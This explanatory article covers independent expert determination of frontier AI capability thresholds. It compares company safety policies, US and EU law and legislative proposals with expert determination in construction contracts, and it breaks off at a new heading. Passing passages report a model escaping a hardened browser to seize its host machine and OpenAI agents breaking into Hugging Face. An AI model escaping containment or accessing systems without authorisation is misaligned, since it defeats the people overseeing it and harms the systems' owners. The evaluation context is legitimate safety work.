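# Independent expert determination of frontier AI capability thresholds

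## What does it mean to decide that an AI capability threshold has been crossed?

In independent expert determination of frontier AI capability thresholds, a neutral specialist or panel, rather than the company that built an AI model, decides whether the model has reached a stated level of ability. The parties agree beforehand to be bound by the decision. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or a notice to government. Several developers have written such thresholds into their safety policies, and legislators have begun to build on those policies, so a model's release date or a laboratory's security rules may depend on whether the model has crossed one. Usually the developer itself decides. Parties to construction contracts have long referred comparable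 technical disputes, such as those over the quality of concrete or the value of unfinished work, to a neutral expert whose answer they must accept except on narrow grounds.

### Capability, compute and risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, contains a typical capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help is judged against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release a model that has crossed this threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also depend on how its developer uses it. A model reaches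 the High level for AI self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A developer can estimate the count before anyone has tested the model, and an outsider can check it fairly easily, but it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds of this general kind "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself when it stops working.

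A risk threshold sets a limit on harm, based on both its probability and its severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a success does. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success would injure 1,000 people. Expected harm is then 100 injuries a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3 per cent, expected harm rises to 300 injuries a year, 200 of them due to the model. A capability threshold covers only what the model adds to an attacker's powers, which here is roughly the rise from 1 to 3 per cent, and the people who set the threshold have to account for the number of attackers and the scale of the damage. A capability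 threshold is therefore more practical in biology, where Anterola and colleagues could not derive a defensible limit on expected harm because successful sophisticated attacks are too rare to supply data.

Company policies mix the types of threshold. Google DeepMind words its biological and cyber thresholds partly in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's describe what a model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold by a model's capabilities together with adequate mitigations, but acknowledges that not everyone uses the term that way. Under this definition, anyone judging whether a threshold has been crossed must also judge the developer's safeguards. OpenAI's framework uses the term for capability alone,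 which is far easier for an outside expert to judge.

### Four jobs that one company often does alone

Using a capability threshold involves setting it, gathering evidence about the model, deciding whether that evidence shows the model has crossed it, and deciding what to do as a result. People conflate these four jobs, largely because a single developer often does all of them. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows where one job ends and the next begins.

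The 2025 framework defined the threshold before OpenAI tested Astra. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the test material in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also ran expert-led trials in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host machine.

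OpenAI decided in two steps that Astra had crossed the threshold. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached one. It made separate decisions about how to respond, including which internal work to pause, how long to delay parts of development and release, and which customers would get the strongest cyber functions. The process does not logically require the same organisation to make all these decisions.

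Expert determination is a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the threshold must already exist. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity after it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. But Anthropic's scaling policy contained no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no duty under the policy, and an outside expert could not have resolved the discrepancy.

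Where to draw the line depends partly on how much danger people ought to accept, which technical skill does not settle. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk. Between August and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked 166 experts who should set thresholds. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), AI companies alone scored −1.43, governments alone scored −0.42, and panels drawn from governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected groups scored 1.08.

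The same experts answered differently on who should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold, preferring accredited third parties (1.28) to state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Of all 98 statements in the survey, they agreed most with the one that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The results are two years old, and most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Still, the split is sensible, because broad representation gives legitimacy to a choice about acceptable danger but does much less for a judgement about laboratory results. An accredited tester may also confirm a result without any power to bind the developer to it, so verification falls short of a decision.

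There is also a case for separating the judgement from the choice of consequences. A panel that must decide at the same time whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether to stop a profitable release will be tempted to let the second decision influence the first. Separation cannot remove this temptation entirely, because panel members will generally know what a "yes" triggers, but it lets them give a finding without having to defend a penalty.

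### Why the judgement is hard

Testers cannot responsibly ask a novice to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they measure related abilities instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports four tests bearing on the novice threshold, all of which cover laboratory know-how and fixing failed experiments. For each test, the company set an "indicative threshold" based on the performance of human experts. Astra exceeded this threshold on 322 virology questions (56 per cent against 31) and on a set of unpublished laboratory procedures (48 per cent against about 36), but fell short on errors planted in published protocols (41 per cent against 54).

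Whether Astra exceeded the line on the remaining test, 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, depended on the scoring. Its raw score was 63 per cent, below the line of 80. But Astra had declined to answer many questions, since OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests of this kind, and a refusal may hide knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent, which brought the number of tests on which Astra exceeded the line from two to three out of four. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, adding that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative and that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. The framework allows for this reasoning because it bases the finding on both test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which someone has to exercise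 because no scoring rule can replace it.

Even when test results are clear, a threshold's wording can make it hard to decide whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, found its own lower biological threshold too loosely specified to say with confidence whether a model passes it. The company also wrote that many models already meet its upper threshold, which concerns significant help to expert-backed teams, if the text is read literally. It did not adopt the literal reading, saying that the wording does not match the risk it had in mind, and it expects to revise the text. That may well be the right view of the risk, but Anthropic was interpreting a rule that it had written and that applied to its own models.

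Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training and computing power. In the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps, performance improved by up to 59 per cent when testers raised the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack within one limit may therefore complete it within a higher one. Failure to find an ability shows only that this much effort did not find it, although a single sound demonstration can establish that the model has it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

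This inequality explains why many findings fall into a middle category. OpenAI treated its earlier model GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, and Anthropic declared a provisional, precautionary crossing for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An expert could accept that nobody can rule out a crossing while rejecting the claim that the model has crossed, so whoever refers the question to an expert has to specify which claim is in issue.

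The last difficulty is incentives and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which a developer competes on speed and capability while also deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. Outside assessors may be free of that conflict, but they often lack the access needed to judge risk, and a developer that grants access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Deciding that a threshold has been crossed can also slow a developer's work and raise its costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads remained paused eleven days after the first warning, and that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The company also halted one form of training on its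 latest models for two weeks, though that pause was partly a response to a separate incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A developer can decide, against its own commercial interest, that a threshold has been crossed, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI's precautionary finding in biology is weaker evidence of candour, because the company had already treated earlier models as High and so probably had most of the required safeguards in place. The main objection to self-judgement is that when a developer decides a threshold has not been crossed, outsiders can seldom tell whether it judged carefully or chose the convenient answer.

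### Five ways of bringing in an outsider

In expert determination, parties agree to have a neutral specialist decide a technical question and to be bound by the answer. Their contract and the expert's terms of appointment, together called the instructions, define the question and the expert's powers.

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. The parties submit their dispute, including any legal issues, to a tribunal that hears evidence and argument from each side. Legislation supports the process, and courts enforce the award much as they would a judgment.

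Statutory adjudication is a fast process available under UK law to parties to construction contracts, normally with a decision within 28 days of the referral. The decision has interim binding force, so the parties must obey it now, though a later and fuller process may reverse it.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The auditor reports a conclusion, and someone else decides how to respond.

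An advisory panel is a group of specialists who recommend an answer to a company, minister or regulator. The recipient still makes the decision and may reject the advice.

| Process | Who decides | Does the ruling bind? | How can a party challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | A specialist whom the parties choose or a neutral appointing body names | Yes, by contract, and usually for good | In court, on narrow grounds such as fraud, bias or departure from the instructions; also manifest error (an obvious mistake that affects the result) if the contract says so |
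| Arbitration | A tribunal of one or more arbitrators | Yes, by agreement and under statute | In court, chiefly for lack of jurisdiction or serious procedural unfairness; some legal systems allow limited appeals on points of law |
| Statutory adjudication | An adjudicator whom the parties or a nominating body name | Yes, for the time being | By resisting enforcement for lack of jurisdiction or serious unfairness, or by taking the dispute afresh to a court or arbitrator |
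| Audit | The auditor reaches a conclusion; whoever relies on it decides what to do | No, unless a contract or law attaches a consequence | By correcting factual errors before the report is final, or by disputing the findings afterwards |
| Advisory panel | The body that asked for the advice | No | There is no ruling to challenge; the recipient can decline the advice |

The processes also differ in where the facts come from. An arbitrator ordinarily rules on the evidence and arguments that the parties present. An expert may investigate and draw on specialist knowledge, within the limits of the instructions, and could in principle run new tests on a model instead of relying on the developer's account of earlier tests. That power would be especially useful where one side holds nearly all the evidence, provided the contract also requires that side to give the expert access to its systems.

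## Who makes that decision today?

Under most current arrangements, the developer decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, and under the others a government does. Outsiders test models, criticise the developer's reasoning and raise alarms, but no neutral expert makes the final decision under the leading companies' policies, California's law or the European Union's AI Act. Some American proposals come closer, because an outside evaluator's finding would allow a government to act.

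### Company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers, among other things, whether it believes it has crossed the policy's thresholds. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

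The two executives report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The policy requires their approval of a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the executives have made it.

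Outside reviewers have a formal role, but Anthropic decides whether the main condition for involving them is met. It must commission a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed when models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed this threshold, it no longer has to commission the review most likely to expose the mistake. The trust partly remedies this because it can request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers.

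Reviewers see the report with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may publicly disagree with the report's main claims, but the policy does not oblige the company to change its decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, cites a stock-market filing of 10 November to report that Anthropic itself decided it had met its research-acceleration threshold. Anthropic states in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate.

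The people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed also help change the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and in May it rewrote the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level or slows. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That reasoning is defensible, and the company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. Even so, an expert assessing in August whether the threshold had been crossed would have had to apply a different test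 from one assessing it in June.

Crossing a capability threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It will delay development to meet a comparable standard in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Having an outsider judge whether a threshold has been crossed would therefore change little unless crossing it also triggered firmer duties.

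OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company, oversees the company's framework and reviews the safeguards for dangerous models. The group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. Under the 2025 framework, that means the chief executive or a designee. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand the information needed to do so. These rules may soon change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

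Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on committees. The company runs early warning tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one of its thresholds, called critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, an alert leads to a response plan, which goes to corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council for approval. If a model has reached a critical level, the company generally releases it only after the appropriate body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. That version does not specify an officer who decides whether a model has reached the level, so an outsider would find it harder than at Anthropic or OpenAI to know whose judgement to question.

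### State laws in the United States

Some American states have turned these voluntary policies into legal duties, but developers still make the decision. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states with "frontier safety framework statutes" (ARI, 2026): California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and how they use third parties in assessing risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. But the statute does not set a capability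 threshold or require an outsider to decide whether a model has crossed one.

The state has some power to challenge the developer's answer. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly announced that its model had not crossed a biological threshold would therefore face no penalty if its mistake was honest and reasonable. Courts defer to an expert's determination in a similar way, but here they would be deferring to the developer, which has an interest in the answer.

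New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same model. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The office can check whether a developer complies, but the developer still applies its own thresholds. Illinois's law also bases its legal duties on a framework that the developer writes.

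### How the European Union designates a model

The AI Act gives a public authority a decision that American state laws leave to companies, though the decision is broader than whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a weapon. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 51 applies these duties to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

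Because that comparison is hard to make, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks. The provider must substantiate this argument, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. If the provider fails to give notice, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

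The Commission may also bring a model below the compute line within the rules by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert to the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons.

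After an alert from the scientific panel, the Commission may investigate. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary with access to the source code, or appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union counts as having a high impact on the market. The Commission does not have to designate a model because of an alert, and if it declines, it does not have to answer each of the panel's reasons.

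A provider that disagrees with a designation made on these criteria can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission may then decide to reassess it. If it keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Outside court, the provider can therefore challenge the decision only with the body that made it.

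The scientific panel has the expertise needed for an expert determination and can raise a question even if the provider objects, but its answer is not binding. Designation also settles only whether the extra duties apply. Providers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show how they comply. Under the code, each provider defines its own risk tiers, based on capabilities, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that assessment and demand changes, but the provider makes the first judgement about a specific dangerous ability.

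### Federal power without an agreed threshold

The United States government has already overruled developers. According to ARI, the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" in the summer of 2026. In June, days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the administration ordered the company to cut off access to it, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous, pointing out that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown it hardly any evidence. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article, concluded that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. A neutral expert could have compared the models and examined the government's evidence in confidence, but would have had no threshold to apply because the criteria were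 unspecified.

The White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. External auditors could find that a model had crossed a threshold even if the company had missed or denied it, but under the reported terms the company and its board would still decide how to respond. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up this part of the accord as "police yourselves".

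Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) outlines a Senate draft, reported in September, that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both proposals would give the government the final power. An earlier House draft, from June, relied on twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

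The June draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress did this without saying who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it could remove the states' limited checks on a developer's judgement and leave no clear decision-maker in their place.

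### What the developers propose

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, also published in June 2026, provides for federal evaluation of frontier models but does not let the evaluators block a release, so a developer could release a model that a government laboratory had found dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, found that OpenAI had specified the displacement of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to settle those last three points before anyone could say who decides that a model has reached a threshold.

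Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which goes further. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see an unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a separate risk assessment. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter the release of unsafe models.

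In one version, a government agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The list includes missing reports, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and an evaluation done with too little time or access. It also includes a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards in place. If the evaluator made such a finding, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on further releases even if the developer judged the model safe. This version gives an outsider real authority over the facts, and of all these proposals it comes nearest to expert determination.

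It still falls short in two ways. The evaluator's finding would allow the agency to seek a remedy but not require it to. And the evaluator would judge overall risk, including the strength of the safeguards, which is a much broader question than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to seek its remedies in court. If catastrophe were imminent, a temporary order could take effect immediately and expire after a set period unless the court upheld it. Such an order would be binding in the interim, much as UK law provides for construction disputes.

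Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, sets a higher bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk, a warning role similar to that of the scientific panel in Europe. The department would then decide whether to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* concludes that no other agency could in effect stop a model.

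This bar is a risk threshold, so the evaluator would have to forecast harm as well as test the model. The word "imminent" makes this harder, because an evaluator who is certain that a model has a dangerous ability may not know when someone will exploit it.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader set of rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Someone would have to judge whether a new model is that much stronger, and the developer has an interest in saying that it is not. Anthropic has paused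 the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it made that decision itself.

Amodei also argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If lawmakers agreed, a ruling that a model had not crossed a threshold would free the developer from the duties attached to that threshold, but people the model later harmed could still sue.

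The table compares who does what under the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold? | Who tests? | Who decides on a crossing? | Who can overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, sometimes with outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, where the policy requires their approval |
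| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | OpenAI, sometimes with outsiders | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, sometimes with outsiders | The company, whose governance bodies approve the response | No outside body under the framework |
| California's and New York's laws | The developer | The developer, with any outsiders it engages | The developer | No outside body directly; the state can penalise breaches |
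| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | EU legislators; the Commission can amend the compute figure | The provider; the Commission or its appointed experts may also test | The Commission, where the provider contests the presumption or the model needs designation | The EU courts |
| White House accord | No common capability threshold in the reported terms | Companies and their auditors | The company, under board oversight | No outside body in the reported terms |
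| OpenAI's blueprint | Largely unspecified | Federal evaluators | Largely unspecified | Federal evaluators cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's June framework | Legislators, with periodic agency review of which developers it covers | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer or the evaluator makes the risk finding; the agency decides whether to act | The courts |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Congress | Registered evaluators | The Commerce Department | The courts, unless the statute limits review |
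| Amodei's November principles | Legislators | Developers, auditors and embedded evaluators | The government, for blocking training | A matter for the eventual legislation |

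## How does expert determination work in construction?

Expert determination starts with a contract that the parties usually sign long before they know what they will dispute. In an invented example, a contractor has promised that a gas-fired power plant will deliver at least 400 megawatts in a 72-hour performance test. Gas turbines produce less power in warm air, so the contract requires the parties to correct the reading to what it would have been at 15°C. The meters record an average of 388 megawatts. The contractor corrects this to 402 using the temperature at the turbine's air inlet, while the owner corrects it to 397 using a weather station at the edge of the site, where the air was cooler. The owner owes the last £10 million of the price if the plant passed, and the contractor owes damages for every missing megawatt if it failed.

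Both sides accept the threshold and the raw reading, but they need someone to decide whether the reading shows that the plant reached the threshold.

### From the clause to the payment

*Use of Expert Determinations to Resolve Sale and Purchase and Valuation Disputes*, by MacGregor and Maclay, two accountants who have often served as experts, reproduces a typical clause. The parties have 30 days to settle the matter themselves, after which either may refer it to an expert with at least ten years' qualified experience. If they cannot agree on an expert, the president of the accountants' professional body names one. The clause comes from company sales, but the same procedure applies to the power plant, where an engineering institution would name the expert. The terms normally add that the person acts "as expert and not as arbitrator", which keeps the ruling outside arbitration legislation and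 its rights of challenge.

The contractor begins by sending a written notice that identifies the test, the two corrected figures and the clause. The parties then look for an expert. In accounting they often find one themselves, because the specialists at the large firms know one another and will recommend a respected competitor. Otherwise they apply to the appointing body. In 2016 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales received 49 applications and made 34 appointments, while the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors received 1,345 applications under its scheme. Parties arrange many more appointments privately.

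A named expert has no authority until the expert and both parties agree on fees, terms and the exact question. In the dispute between Cream Holdings and a Mr Davenport, the president of the accountants' institute chose a firm, which produced a valuation although Davenport had rejected its terms. The Court of Appeal held the appointment invalid. The president named a replacement, who could start only after further proceedings in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. A party that expects to lose can also stall by disputing the list of issues. MacGregor and Maclay once avoided this by taking draft terms to the first meeting between two multinationals, then printing the agreed version and having both sides sign it before they left.

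For the power plant, the parties might instruct the expert to decide whether the corrected average output reached 400 megawatts. An expert given only that question could not also decide how much the owner should pay. The expert also could not safely choose between the two thermometers without authority to interpret the contract, because the parties disagree about what "air temperature" means in it. Experts can decide such legal points only with the parties' authority. Accountants, for example, have ruled on the meaning of "free cash" in a sale agreement. Sometimes the parties agree that an independent lawyer will answer the legal question and that the expert will rely on the answer.

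The parties exchange arguments on a timetable. The timetable that MacGregor and Maclay describe as typical takes twelve weeks if the expert needs only one round of questions.

| Stage | Working days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties hand over the basic documents | 5 | 5 |
| Each party makes a detailed first submission | 10 | 15 |
| Each party answers the other's submission | 15 | 30 |
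| The expert sends questions, copied to both sides | 5 | 35 |
| The parties reply | 10 | 45 |
| The expert gives a reasoned ruling | 15 or more | 60 or more |

An expert deciding a dispute about a power plant would almost certainly visit the site, which is rarely necessary in a dispute about accounts. The expert would check where each thermometer is and when it was last calibrated, and compare the owner's and contractor's figures with the logs in the plant's control system. If the instructions allow it, the expert could have the turbine run again with both instruments recording.

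An English judge chooses between the evidence that the parties bring, which in a technical case usually means the testimony of rival specialists. Unlike an expert appointed to decide a dispute, the judge may not make private inquiries or substitute a personal opinion about turbines for that evidence.

Experts are more cautious in practice than in theory. MacGregor and Maclay decide only on what the parties have submitted, and if they know of something important that nobody has mentioned, they ask both sides to comment on it. They copy every substantive message to both parties. Where the parties are competitors, one side's confidential documents may go only to an independent lawyer acting for the other. Oral hearings are rare, and cross-examination of witnesses is rarer. One hearing involved 40 people and was hard to schedule, but in another case it helped the experts to watch the parties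 demonstrate the spreadsheet models central to the dispute. These precautions matter more for an engineer who runs new tests than for an accountant who reads files, because the parties cannot respond to evidence they have not seen.

The ruling may be a single sheet stating a number or a document of several hundred pages. Some clients prefer a ruling without reasons because it is cheaper and gives the loser less to challenge. Such rulings are becoming less common, as parties increasingly want to know how the expert reached the answer. The ruling may also decide who pays the expert, with the fee split equally or according to each side's success.

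If the expert finds that the plant delivered 402 megawatts, the owner must pay the £10 million because it promised in the contract to accept the expert's finding. Most parties accept the result. If the owner refuses to pay, the contractor can sue on that promise, and the court will not retry the technical dispute unless the owner proves one of the narrow grounds for setting a determination aside.

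### Certifiers, adjudicators and dispute boards

Someone who is meant to be neutral has usually judged the work before the expert does. Under a conventional building contract, an architect or engineer inspects the work as it proceeds and certifies how much the owner owes and when the job is complete. The owner hires and pays this certifier, but the certifier must act fairly towards the contractor. Payment falls due once a certificate is issued, though an arbitrator or court can usually revise the certificate later unless the contract makes it conclusive.

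Statutory adjudication gives a contractor who disputes a certificate, or has not been paid at all, a quick decision from an adjudicator. Under section 108 of the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, a party to a construction contract may give notice of a dispute at any time. The contract must aim to have an adjudicator appointed and the dispute referred to them within seven days of the notice, and the adjudicator must decide within 28 days of the referral. The referring party can agree to up to 14 more days, but a longer extension needs both parties' consent. If a contract does not meet these requirements, the default rules in the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* apply instead. The adjudicator's decision binds the parties until the dispute is finally resolved.

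The Act does not extend this right to installing plant on sites whose main activity is generating power, so the contractor in the example could go to adjudication only if its contract provided for it.

International projects often use contracts published by FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. Under the 2017 editions, the engineer, who must act neutrally, first tries to broker an agreement and makes a ruling if that fails. A party that objects can go to a dispute board under clause 21. The parties appoint the board's one or three members at the start of the project, and the members visit the site regularly, so they know the works before any dispute reaches them. If both parties ask, the board can also informally help them avoid a dispute.

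Once a party refers a dispute, the board has 84 days to decide, and both sides must comply promptly with the decision. A party that objects has 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction. The notice allows the dispute to go to arbitration after a further 28 days set aside for settlement talks, but it does not suspend the duty to comply. The decision initially has interim force, like an adjudicator's, but if neither party sends a notice in time, it becomes final and as conclusive as an expert's.

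### Pay now, argue later

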